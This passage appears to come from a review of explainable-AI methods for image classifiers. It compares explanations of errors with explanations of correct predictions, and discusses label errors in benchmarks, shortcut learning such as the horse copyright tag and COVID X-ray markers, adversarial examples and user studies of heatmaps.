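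In both cases, the images that the classifier got wrong lack the feature behind the errors. When a classifier fails to recognize a purse without a buckle, the image may contain nothing misleading to delete, as when a network misses a link for lack of past events. Barlow can still find the pattern because it compares errors with correct predictions from the same class, and the buckle appears in the correctly classified images.

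Barlow also groups images by the classifier's prediction. Of the images that the classifier labeled as Rhodesian ridgebacks, a breed of dog, 21% showed something else. That share was 32% among images with no sign of a dog collar and about 16% among the rest. The classifier probably used the collar as evidence of the breed, even though it classified most images with collars correctly.

Barlow finds correlations and takes its features from a different network, so the classifier under study may not use them. A developer would have to add or remove a collar to check whether it does. When Singla and colleagues tried Barlow with 14 practitioners at Microsoft, all could describe the feature linked to at least one group of failures, and one remarked that a feature used for seat belts looked like "a hair detector". The study didn't compare Barlow with a tool that explains correct predictions.

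*Leveraging counterfactual concepts for debugging and improving CNN model performance* (Tariq and Zia, 2025) uses correct predictions to detect errors. Its model classifies bird species, and the last layers contain filters that respond to particular visual patterns. For each image, Tariq and Zia use their earlier method to find a smallest set of filters that is enough to preserve the prediction. This is a factual explanation, despite the word "counterfactual" in the title, and it consists of filters instead of parts of the image.

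They build a profile of each species by collecting these filters from the training images that the classifier got right with at least 90% confidence. When the prediction for a new image relies on filters that match the predicted species' profile poorly, they flag it as a possible error. The classifier made 1,769 errors on 5,764 test images. One version of the check caught 541 of them (31%) and wrongly flagged 256 correct predictions. Another caught 680 (38%) and wrongly flagged 370. In both versions, about two-thirds of the flagged predictions were errors, but most errors went undetected.

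Tariq and Zia then retrained the classifier to rely more on the filters in each profile. Test accuracy rose from 69.48% to 70.64%, but further training without the profiles already gave 70.2%, a difference of about 25 images. The 70.64% was also the best result from eight settings, three of which did no better than training without the profiles. The retrained classifier recognized 70% of boat-tailed grackles, up from 30%, but only 30% of American crows, down from 50%. They suggest that the original classifier may have relied on biases to get some species right. If so, it had classified some crows correctly because of a bias, which made the fault harder to notice.

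### Apparent errors that are wrong labels

The reasoning about the 1,000 photos depends on every label being right. In real data some labels are wrong, so a correct prediction can count as an error. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) gives examples from ImageNet, including a digital watch labelled "stopwatch" and a warplane labelled "projectile".

Even a small share of wrong labels can account for a large share of a model's apparent errors. Suppose 60 of 1,000 labels are wrong and the model's predictions never match them. If the model misclassifies 30% of the other 940 images, it makes 282 real errors, and wrong labels account for 18% of the apparent errors. If it misclassifies only 3%, it makes about 28 real errors, and wrong labels account for 68%. So the better the model, the less likely an apparent error is to reveal a fault in it.

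In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller estimated how common wrong labels are in ten widely used test sets. They used an algorithm to flag labels that were unlikely according to a trained model's predictions, then asked five people about each flagged image, or about a sample in the largest sets. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. On average, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong. In the 50,000 ImageNet images normally used for testing, the algorithm flagged 5,440 labels, and the reviewers rejected 2,916 of them, or 5.8% of the whole set. For 597 of the 2,916, a majority thought both the given label and the algorithm's suggestion were right.

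The true figure is higher, because Northcutt and colleagues checked only what the algorithm flagged. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the whole ImageNet set and found that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect. A third of the images fit more than one label, and 3.8% showed nothing from any of the thousand classes.

The share is higher still among the images that models get wrong. For *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues reviewed every mistake that a few of the best ImageNet models still made. Nearly half were not mistakes, while 40% were errors obvious to a human reviewer. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examines ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of images that models had failed on, and estimates that about 36% of its labels are wrong.

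Qi and Wang (2026), in *When Repair Accuracy Misleads*, found a similar share for a model that answers questions about images. They generated yes-or-no questions automatically from existing annotations, and one of them then checked 100 answers marked wrong. Only 45 were clear errors by the model. In 37 cases the stored answer was wrong, and 18 were ambiguous. In one rejected example, the annotation recorded a sandwich on a plate that held chicken.

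Training a model on its errors can make these mistakes worse. When Qi and Wang trained a model on its apparent errors without checking them, its accuracy on a separate set of questions fell from 87.4% to 80.8%. On negated questions about objects that weren't in the image, it fell from 88% to 4%. When they first removed the errors where three other AI models disagreed with the stored answer, overall accuracy rose to 92.4%.

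*Learning from Failure* and *Just Train Twice* both give more weight to images that a network is slow to learn, which risks giving more weight to mislabelled images. Nam and colleagues point out that networks also tend to learn randomly labelled images late. A high early loss therefore doesn't distinguish a husky in snow from a wolf that someone labelled "husky" by mistake.

If a faithful explanation shows that the model recognized the watch by its digital display, the developer can see that the label is wrong.

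Wrong labels can also cause a model's errors to be scored as correct. Northcutt and colleagues found that, on mislabelled test images, larger models matched the original wrong labels more often than smaller models did, and the corrected labels less often. The larger models had apparently learned some of the labellers' systematic mistakes. A developer who examines only the recorded errors will miss wrong answers that match wrong labels.

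## Shortcuts and weaknesses found through correct predictions

A shortcut causes no errors on images where it leads to the right answer, so a developer who studies only the errors will miss it if it works as well on the test images as it did in training. Explanations of correct predictions have exposed several such shortcuts, and these cases are the strongest evidence against the insight claim.

### A classifier that recognized horses by a tag

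Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photos showing 20 kinds of object. One was a neural network pretrained on ImageNet. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older method that describes an image by statistics of its small patches. They were almost equally good at finding horses, with an average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

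To see what each classifier relied on, the researchers made heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides a classifier's score among the pixels of the image. LRP starts from the score and works backward one layer at a time. Each unit passes its share of the score, its relevance R, back to the units that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ

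Here zᵢⱼ is the contribution of unit i to unit j. If a unit has a relevance of 6 and received contributions of 2 and 1 from two units, it passes relevance of 4 and 2 back to them. Each unit passes back all of its relevance, so the relevance of all the pixels adds up to the original score.

For a photo of a horse and rider, the network's heatmap marked the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's marked the lower left corner, which contained a small copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse photos in the collection had such a tag, and nobody had noticed in almost a decade of use.

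One heatmap could be a fluke, and nobody can study thousands. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which sorts heatmaps into groups:

1. It computes a heatmap for every image of interest, such as all the horse photos.
2. It shrinks the heatmaps to the same small size, which makes them easier to compare.
3. It applies spectral clustering, a technique that links similar items and then looks for groups with few links between them.
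4. It estimates how many groups there are from the eigenvalues, a series of numbers that the clustering produces. A large jump from one eigenvalue to the next indicates clearly separated groups.

A person then looks at a few groups instead of every heatmap. For horses, SpRAy found four groups. In one, the Fisher vector classifier relied on the horse and rider, and in another, on wooden hurdles and other riding equipment. In the other two, it relied on the tag, with upright photos in one group and wide photos in the other.

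To confirm the finding, the researchers removed the tag from a horse photo. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognized the horse, while the network's answer stayed the same. When they pasted the tag into a photo of a sports car, the classifier labeled the car a horse.

The tagged photo also counts against the ease claim. The prediction was correct, but it had no redundant support, so removing one small patch overturned it.

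The classifier's errors would probably have revealed much less. Most of the horses it missed would have been in photos without a tag, so the heatmaps could not have highlighted one. A false alarm would have revealed the classifier's reliance on the tag only if a photo of something else had one, and the tags were distinctive of horse photos.

However, the scores did contain a clue, because the network beat the Fisher vector classifier by 14 points on cows, 24 on sheep and 34 on dogs, but by only one on horses. A developer who wondered why the weaker classifier did so well on horses would have had a reason to examine its correct predictions.

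The network also used a shortcut. It accepts only square images, so the researchers had filled the margins of other photos by repeating the pixels at the border. Around airplanes this usually produced plain blue margins, which the network learned to treat as a sign of an airplane. The researchers missed this when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes, but found it using SpRAy. Changing how they filled the margins strongly affected the network's output.

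Errors can expose a shortcut if someone finds the right image. The Fisher vector classifier recognized boats mainly by the water, and when Lapuschkin and colleagues gave it a photo of a shipwreck on land, it predicted "aeroplane". But boats on dry land are rare in photo collections, so ordinary tests produce few such errors.

### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

During the first year of the pandemic, researchers published many models that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee doubted these models because the positive X-rays often came from one source and the negative ones from another, so a model could score well by recognizing the source. The Allen School (2021), the University of Washington computer science school where the three worked, describes how they tested this suspicion.

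They trained networks the same way as the published studies, then tested them on held-out X-rays from the same data and on X-rays from elsewhere, which stood in for new hospitals. The networks did well on the first set, but their accuracy fell by half on the second. The researchers then trained networks on the second dataset, whose images all came from one region. They expected it to contain fewer differences of this kind, but these networks also did worse on outside data.

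To find the cause, they made heatmaps. Some highlighted the lungs, but others highlighted the letters that label the patient's left or right side, the corners of the image, or the diaphragm. They also trained generative networks to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. DeGrave told Physics World (*Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*) that the classifiers usually assigned the altered images to the opposite class. Each altered image is a counterfactual, and the generator's changes must include something the classifier relied on. Swapping the written markers between a positive and a negative X-ray also affected the classifiers' performance.

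The failure on outside data showed that something was wrong but not what. Accuracy could also have dropped because the new hospitals had different machines or sicker patients. The heatmaps and altered images pointed to particular features, such as the written markers. Neither published account separates explanations of correct predictions from explanations of errors. But the networks classified most X-rays from their own source correctly, so most explanations of those X-rays would have been of correct predictions.

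Testing on outside data can also miss a shortcut, since two hospitals may mark their X-rays in the same way. *“KAIZEN” method realizing implementation of deep-learning models for COVID-19 CT diagnosis* cites DeGrave and colleagues' warning that testing on outside data is not enough and that developers should also examine what a model relies on.

*Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* presents heatmaps only for X-rays of COVID-19 patients that a network had classified correctly. The heatmaps consistently marked medically relevant areas, mostly in the lower lungs and around the edge of the heart. A more detailed kind of heatmap also marked heart monitor wires, breathing tubes and written annotations. The researchers call these possible shortcuts. The heatmaps alone can't confirm this, and the researchers didn't test whether removing a tube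 or an annotation changed the prediction.

### Shortcuts in models trained without labels

Many medical classifiers now build on a foundation model, a large model that has learned from huge amounts of data without labels for any particular task. If the foundation model relies on a shortcut, every classifier built on it may do so too. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for such shortcuts. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.)

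Researchers built a COVID-19 classifier on PubMedCLIP, a foundation model for medical images. All the positive X-rays and some of the negative ones came from a public collection on GitHub. The other negative X-rays came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The classifier's accuracy on the test images was 88.6%, averaged over positive and negative cases. It classified all 45 NIH images correctly but wrongly reported COVID-19 in 40% of the 25 negative GitHub images, so all its false positives came from GitHub. A developer who knew the sources would have seen this immediately by sorting the errors by source.

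Kauffmann and colleagues found the cause with BiLRP, a method that needs neither the sources nor the diagnoses. PubMedCLIP represents each image as a list of numbers and measures the similarity of two images by multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the products. BiLRP runs LRP on both images for each number in the list, then multiplies the relevance of each patch in one image by the relevance of each patch in the other. For each pair of patches, the sum of these products over all the numbers is the pair's contribution to the similarity.

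PubMedCLIP correctly treated pairs of X-rays from COVID-19 patients as similar, but much of the similarity came from written annotations that appeared in both images. Negative GitHub images were hard to distinguish from positive ones by their annotations, which Kauffmann and colleagues think explains the false alarms. The errors and the correct results were both evidence of the same fault, but only BiLRP showed that the writing was its source.

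PubMedCLIP inherited this reliance on text from CLIP, the general image model it is based on, according to *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, an account by BIFOLD, the Berlin institute behind the study. CLIP learned by matching images with captions, and text inside an image often helps with that.

The researchers also applied BiLRP to CLIP and two other foundation models, SimCLR and BarlowTwins, using everyday photos. CLIP matched two photos of garbage trucks partly by a logo in the corner, while the other two used the truck. On photos of fish, all three relied on the people in the picture. To measure the damage, the researchers trained classifiers on top of each model and tested them on images where these cues no longer helped. One test added a logo to every truck photo, and another kept only fish photos that contained people.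 The table gives the accuracy in percent:

| Model | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo on all | Fish, original | Fish, people in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| BarlowTwins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| Network trained with labels | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

Only CLIP lost much accuracy on trucks, which matches what BiLRP had found. When the researchers removed the parts of an early layer of CLIP that responded most to text, its accuracy with the logos rose from 80.5% to 85.0%, so the explanations had identified a fault well enough to repair it.

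An example from factory inspection shows how suddenly a hidden shortcut can start to cause errors. D2Neighbors, a simple detector, reports a defect when a photo of a product differs too much from photos of sound ones. It missed only 4% of defects across five kinds of product, so explanations of its results on defective products were mostly explanations of correct detections. The heatmaps marked the real defects, but part of each score came from very fine detail in the background. When the researchers switched to better software for shrinking the photos, which smooths out such detail, the detector missed 26% of defects. Blurring its input slightly, so that it never used the fine detail, restored its original performance.

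### How a test can hide a shortcut

Developers usually split one collection of data into a part for training and a part for testing. As a *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out, both parts then often contain the same misleading correlations, and accuracy on the test part stays high. Suppose a shortcut gives the wrong answer for a share q of all images. A test on n images then contains none of these with probability

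(1 − q)ⁿ

If q is one in a thousand and the test has 1,000 images, there is a 37% chance that the shortcut would cause no errors.

Even when the test includes such an image, the developer still has to find it. Suppose the classifier makes one error because of the shortcut and 50 for other reasons. If she explains ten randomly chosen errors, she has a 20% chance of including that one. If the shortcut also determines a fifth of the correct predictions, roughly the share of horse photos with a tag, explaining ten randomly chosen correct predictions gives her an 89% chance of including at least one that relied on the shortcut (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The advantage of explaining errors in the husky and wolf example depended on having enough images with the wrong animal's usual background.

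Some shortcuts do the most harm in untested cases. A chest drain is a tube used to treat a collapsed lung, so a patient with a drain usually has a diagnosis already. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports that classifiers for collapsed lungs did worse on two large X-ray collections once images with drains were removed. A classifier that relies on drains is right about patients already in treatment but less reliable for those who still need a diagnosis.

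### Adversarial examples

Correct predictions can also expose a weakness unrelated to any visible shortcut. To make an adversarial example, someone takes an input that a model classifies correctly, such as a photo, and changes it so slightly that the true answer stays the same but the model's answer changes. The result looks like a counterfactual explanation because the change overturns the prediction. Wachter and colleagues called such an example a counterfactual "by a different name", and their search for a nearby input with a different output can produce either.

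Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, argues that the two differ by definition. For an input x and a model f:

- A counterfactual is the closest input x′ for which f(x′) ≠ f(x).
- An adversarial example is any x′ within a small distance ε of x for which f(x′) ≠ f(x) and f(x′) is also wrong.

A classifier of handwritten digits that was always right would have no adversarial examples, because no input could make it answer incorrectly. It would still have counterfactuals. For example, a small change could turn a 3 into a 9, and the classifier would then correctly answer "9".

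Freiesleben's other example is a loan application. A counterfactual explanation might be that the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned €5,000 more a year and had one loan fewer. An adversarial example might be the same application with two extra pets on the form, which change the decision although they have no bearing on whether the applicant will repay.

The definitions also treat distance differently. A counterfactual should be as close as possible to the original, or it may include changes that made no difference. If a counterfactual application also changed the applicant's gender, she might wrongly conclude that gender had affected the decision. An adversarial example can be somewhat further away and still fool the model. In practice the difference may be small. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal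 and colleagues, 2021) identifies conditions under which popular methods for finding counterfactuals and adversarial examples are equivalent, and derives limits on how far apart their results can be.

In yes-or-no tasks, flipping a wrong prediction makes it correct unless the true answer also changes, and these changes to the input are too small to change the true answer. A search that starts only from errors can therefore never find an adversarial example in such tasks.

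Correct predictions remain easy to overturn in this way, even for classifiers designed to resist it. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (November 2026) reports tests of such classifiers on 1,000 ImageNet photos. The attack could change each color value by at most 4 on a scale from 0 to 255. One classifier's accuracy fell from 75.3% to 38.8%, so the attack overturned nearly half of its correct predictions. Another's fell from 75.0% to 53.6%, a loss of more than a quarter.

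Redundant evidence protects a prediction when a few parts of the input are deleted, but protects it less when every part changes slightly. Suppose a model multiplies each of an image's 150,000 color values, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight of 0.001 or −0.001 and adds up the results to get a score. Changing one value by 4/255 moves the score by less than 0.00002, but changing every value by that amount, each in the direction that lowers the score, lowers it by about 2.4.

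Researchers disagree about why neural networks are so vulnerable. In one of several theories Freiesleben reviews, Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the vulnerability to this kind of adding up. In another, Ilyas and colleagues propose that networks use patterns that people don't, and that these patterns predict the right answer in the data but can be destroyed by small changes. If that is right, adversarial examples reveal something close to a shortcut. But they explain it poorly, because a developer can rarely tell from a faint change across the whole image which pattern the network used.

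### Would a developer notice a shortcut she didn't suspect?

These cases may make explanations look more powerful than they are. DeGrave and colleagues suspected a shortcut before they made any heatmaps. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tests whether explanations reveal a shortcut that the developer doesn't already suspect.

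They planted shortcuts in three image collections: hand X-rays for estimating a child's age group, knee X-rays for detecting arthritis, and photos of dog breeds. The shortcut was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, and it always went with one class. To check that a model had learned it, they added the shortcut to images that the model had assigned to other classes. They counted a model as flawed if it then assigned more than 85% of these images to the shortcut's class, and as normal if it assigned fewer than 10% to that class.

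They then measured how similar the heatmaps of flawed and normal models were, on a scale where 1 means identical. They read scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. These are the results for the hospital tag on hand X-rays:

| Heatmaps compared | Three of the methods | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed model on tagged images, and an ideal map that marks only the tag | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 |
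| Flawed and normal model, images without the tag | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 |
| Flawed and normal model, tagged images | 0.51–0.55 | 0.68 |

When an image contained the tag, the flawed model's heatmaps marked it fairly well. But the normal model's heatmaps often marked it too, although that model didn't rely on it. So a marked tag is only a reason to suspect that a model relies on it, and Lapuschkin and colleagues had to remove and add the tag to confirm their suspicion. No method reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there.

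Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps of images without the tag give a developer no warning. Their results clearly support this only for guided backpropagation, whose heatmaps were nearly the same for both models. The heatmaps from the other three methods differed quite a lot between the models. Those differences would still be little help to a developer, who usually has no normal version of the model for comparison, and a heatmap can't mark a tag that isn't in the image.

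In a second test, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts and didn't warn the other. Participants saw either the predictions alone or one of three kinds of explanation. SmoothGrad produces heatmaps, TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user names, such as stripes, and influence functions find the training images that most affected a prediction. These are the median ratings:

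| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no explanation led participants to reject the flawed model. SmoothGrad and TCAV did lower its rating from 4 to 3, while the normal model's rating stayed at 4, so participants seem to have noticed something. With a warning, only participants who used TCAV rejected the flawed model.

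These results weaken the case for explaining correct predictions but don't eliminate it. To confirm a shortcut, Adebayo and colleagues advise developers to explain images that contain it, for the class it is correlated with. If the test data has the same correlation as the training data, a flawed model will get most of those images right, so developers who follow the advice will mostly be explaining correct predictions. But they can follow it only if they already suspect the shortcut. Lapuschkin and colleagues found the horse tag without suspecting it, helped by a visible tag on a fifth of the horse photos and a second classifier whose heatmaps looked different.

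Later tests have been more encouraging. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare all kinds of explanation by how well they help detect a shortcut the user doesn't know about, and argues that some may be effective. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (September 2026) describes a test in which researchers planted five misleading sounds in the training data, and the classifiers learned four of them as shortcuts. Their method looks for sounds that recur in the explanations and uses an AI model to describe them, so nobody has to guess the shortcut in advance. It clearly identified three of the four shortcuts and raised no false alarms on classifiers without one. It described the fourth, wind, only as a continuous sound.

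## What people learn from explanations of errors

Even when a heatmap marks exactly the right patch of an image, a person who doesn't notice the fault learns nothing from it. Whether they notice it depends partly on what they already know. A developer reviewing a model's errors after a test has the true answers, but a user deciding whether to accept a prediction doesn't, and may be relying on the explanation to find out whether the model is wrong.

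The terse scam and the school note had the same explanation, "prize", so she can't use it to tell which of the two predictions is wrong. The claim that explanations of errors reveal more about a model's limits may therefore be true for the developer but not for the user.

### How people would correct a misread digit

Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, asked people to produce their own counterfactual explanations of errors. The researchers trained one classifier on handwritten digits (98.9% accurate) and another on quick drawings of bicycles, giraffes, helicopters, mushrooms and pizzas (97.0% accurate). They then randomly picked 50 misclassified digits and 30 misclassified drawings.

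Forty-two computer science students edited the digits, and five more edited the drawings in a pilot study. For each image, they saw the correct label and the classifier's label, such as "3" for a 5. They then drew or erased lines to help the classifier label the image correctly. Half of the digit group were told to make the smallest changes needed.

Four algorithms modified the same images. Min-Edit, from Wachter and colleagues, searches for the smallest change that alters the prediction. CEM-PN and VLK also keep changes small but favor results that resemble real images. Revise redraws the image with a generative network, so its result can look quite different from the original.

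The students changed the digits significantly more than Min-Edit, CEM-PN and VLK did. Revise changed them about as much as the students or more, depending on how the researchers added up the differences between pixels. Students told to change as little as possible made smaller edits than the other students, but still larger ones than the three minimal methods.

Delaney and colleagues then measured how typical the edited images were of the right class. The table gives two of their measures. One is the classifier's average confidence over repeated runs with random parts of the network switched off. For the other, they trained a simple program only on the edited images and reported its accuracy on new images as a percentage of its accuracy when trained on typical examples.

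| Who made the edits | Confidence, digits | Confidence, drawings | Value as examples, digits | Value as examples, drawings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-Edit | 0.62 | 0.34 | 43% | 41% |
| CEM-PN | 0.59 | 0.19 | 43% | 41% |
| VLK | 0.66 | 0.31 | 49% | 46% |
| Revise | 0.33 | 0.16 | 46% | 49% |
| People | 0.94 | 0.71 | 50% | 56% |

People's edits scored best on both measures, although VLK's digits were nearly as good to learn from. Revise did best on a third measure, which was how much an image stands out from its neighbors. The researchers averaged all the participants' versions of an image before comparing the result with the algorithms' versions. The average of many handwritten 5s tends to look like a typical 5, so this step may exaggerate how typical each person's edit was. Averaging can't explain why the edits were larger, because it can only bring them closer to the original.

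The classifier mistook one of the drawings, a helicopter, for a mushroom. People edited it by adding rotor blades. Three of the algorithms made invisible changes to a few pixels, and Revise found no answer. A developer can learn from an invisible edit that the classifier was close to the right answer, but not what it misread. The edit is in effect an adversarial example in reverse, correcting an error instead of causing one. This is less of a problem with link predictors, because the developer can read a deleted message.

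The edits people made are easier to understand, but they may reveal little about the classifier. Someone who turns a messy 5 into a neat one shows what a 5 looks like, but almost any classifier would accept the result. Such an edit may also change several things at once, making it hard to tell which one mattered. The developer would learn more by adding only the rotor blades and checking whether the label changed.

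Participants added pixels more often than they erased them, as one would expect when an error comes from missing evidence. CoDy can only delete, so it cannot produce explanations that add evidence.

### A reader who knows the prediction is wrong

Delaney and colleagues didn't test whether people understood the classifier better after seeing an edit, but they describe an earlier experiment by Cai and colleagues (2019) that asked people about their understanding. In it, 1,150 people drew everyday objects for a classifier to recognize. Like the developer, they could tell when the classifier was wrong, because they knew what they had drawn. Some then saw other drawings of the same object, such as more avocados, while others saw similar drawings of different objects, such as a pear or a potato.

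The explanations affected people's ratings of the system, and of their own understanding of it, only when the classifier got the drawing wrong. For readers who know the right answer, this supports the claim that explanations of errors give more insight. But only the drawings of the same object helped, not the pears and potatoes, which are closer to counterfactual explanations. Ratings also measure how well people feel they understand a system, which may differ from how well they can predict what it will do.

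Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, tested what people could do with explanations. They recruited 43 people with machine learning experience and discarded one person's answers. In one task, participants compared two models meant to detect buses and trains. The researchers had trained one on correct labels and the other on cars, vans and trucks labelled as buses and trains, so the second raised false alarms on cars. Participants studied 32 examples with the models' predictions and the true answers, then judged which model was more likely to be right about new images.

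Some participants saw no explanations. Others saw heatmaps from SmoothGrad or from GradCAM, which marks the regions of an image that contributed to a prediction. Another group saw "oracle" heatmaps, which the researchers designed to reveal the answer. Participants saw the heatmaps either only while studying the examples or throughout the task.

Accuracy was 68% without explanations and between 49% and 80% in the six groups with heatmaps. None of the six differed significantly from the group without explanations. Even the oracle groups reached only 72% and 76%. Each group had about six people, so the study could easily have missed a useful benefit.

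In their written descriptions of the models, however, five of the 12 people with oracle heatmaps described the false alarms on cars, compared with one of the six without explanations and three of the 24 with SmoothGrad or GradCAM. A very clear explanation may therefore help a developer recognize a fault even if it doesn't help her choose better between models.

Heatmaps may also have distracted people. In another task, participants predicted whether blurring part of an image would change a model's answer. Blurring didn't change the answer when the model had detected no bus or train in the original image. Five of the six people without explanations described this pattern, but only three of the 24 who saw SmoothGrad or GradCAM heatmaps did. One person who saw GradCAM heatmaps decided instead that the model had trouble with vehicles at certain angles.

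Im and colleagues noticed that people who had heatmaps for every image mostly interpreted each one separately, while people who had them only for the examples were more likely to look for similar examples. This may explain why the second group was more successful in some cases, though the groups are too small to be sure. It also suggests that a developer should compare an error with similar predictions before drawing a conclusion from its explanation.

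Explanations worked better for the students who looked at huskies and wolves, perhaps because a snowy background is easy to recognize once a heatmap isolates it. Neither that study nor the one by Im and colleagues separated explanations of errors from explanations of correct predictions. A direct test would divide developers into four groups. Two would study a model's errors, one with explanations and one without, and the other two would study its correct predictions in the same way. All four would see the true answers, then predict what the model does with new inputs. If explanations helped developers more when they studied errors than when they studied correct predictions, the insight claim would hold for developers.

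### A reader who has to find the error

Researchers have tested the user's position more often. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2022), in *HIVE*, ran 19 studies with 50 people each. They tested four kinds of explanation on photos of birds, and two of them also on everyday photos from ImageNet:

- GradCAM produces a heatmap for an ordinary classifier.
- BagNet is a classifier that collects evidence from small patches of the image. It displays the evidence for each class as a heatmap, adds up the values and predicts the class with the highest total.
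- ProtoPNet is a classifier that matches parts of the image to patches from training photos.
- ProtoTree makes similar matches in a series of yes-or-no steps.

In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible answers and chose the one they thought was right, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. In the main studies, the researchers hid the names of the classes to keep people from relying on what they already knew about birds or objects. These are the results in percent:

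| Explanation and photos | Believed when correct | Believed when wrong | Found the right answer when the model was correct | Found the right answer when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM, birds | 72.4 | 67.2 | 71.2 | 26.4 |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6 | 57.6 | 45.6 | 32.0 |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2 | 53.6 | 54.5 | – |
| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0 | 62.8 | 33.8 | – |
| GradCAM, ImageNet | 70.8 | 55.2 | 51.2 | 30.0 |
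| BagNet, ImageNet | 66.0 | 64.4 | 38.4 | 26.0 |

With every method, participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions. Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations create trust even when the model is wrong. The study doesn't measure how much trust the explanations added, because it had no group without them. The predictions were unnamed, so people in such a group would have had nothing to judge.

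A user could learn little from an explanation that fails to convince her. Suppose a bird classifier is right 80% of the time, and she rejects a prediction whenever its explanation doesn't convince her. With GradCAM's figures, 23% of the predictions she rejects would be errors, barely more than the 20% she would get by rejecting at random. With ProtoPNet's figures, 30% would be errors.

In the distinction task, people did much better when the model was correct. Kim and colleagues suggest that explanations of correct predictions may be more coherent and convincing. Participants may also have tended to choose whichever answer the model favored, which is right only when the model is. The GradCAM results on birds fit this second explanation. When the model was wrong, people identified its prediction in 53.6% of cases but the true answer in only 26.4%.

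In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 people whether a classifier had labelled photos correctly. Everyone saw the photo, the label and the classifier's confidence. Some also saw a heatmap or the three most similar training photos with the predicted label, while a control group saw no explanation. The classifier was wrong about two-thirds of the photos, half of which the researchers had altered to fool it.

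On ImageNet photos, people judged 72.4% of the labels correctly with the confidence score alone and 72.6% when they also had a GradCAM heatmap, which is computed from the classifier. They reached 72.1% with a heatmap that marks the main object without using the classifier. GradCAM was therefore hardly more useful than a heatmap that contained no information about the classifier. Nguyen and colleagues observed that heatmaps often marked the main object whether the classifier was right or wrong.

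The heatmaps looked more useful when the researchers weighted the results to match the ordinary mix of ImageNet photos, most of which the classifier gets right. Accuracy was then 84.8% with confidence alone and as high as 88.8% with heatmaps.

Similar training photos raised accuracy on the study's original mix to 76.1%. In one case, the classifier mistook a bee-eater for a lorikeet. Three photos of lorikeets, which have a distinctive blue and orange pattern, made the error easy to see even for someone who didn't know the true answer, because they could compare the birds themselves. In a small test with 11 machine learning researchers, those shown similar photos judged 76.7% of labels correctly, compared with 68.0% for those shown GradCAM.

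The same method lowered people's accuracy when they couldn't make the comparison. On photos of dog breeds, people were 61.7% accurate with the confidence score alone but 57.2% accurate with similar photos. If a Bernese mountain dog and a Gordon setter look alike to a user, three photos of the wrong breed seem to confirm the label. On dog photos altered to fool the classifier, both heatmaps and similar photos tended to make people agree with its mistakes.

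Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, found the same difficulty with text. In their study, 136 people each read eight passages. Each passage had a question and an answer that supposedly came from an AI, and participants judged whether the answer was correct. They accepted 515 of the 544 correct answers but rejected only 283 of the 544 wrong ones, even though they could check each answer against the passage.

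Most participants also saw an explanation, either highlighted words or a written reason. None of the explanations significantly improved their judgments compared with seeing no explanation. Participants rated explanations of correct answers as more helpful and higher in quality than explanations of wrong ones. People who trusted the AI more tended to judge less accurately, as expected when half of its answers are wrong.

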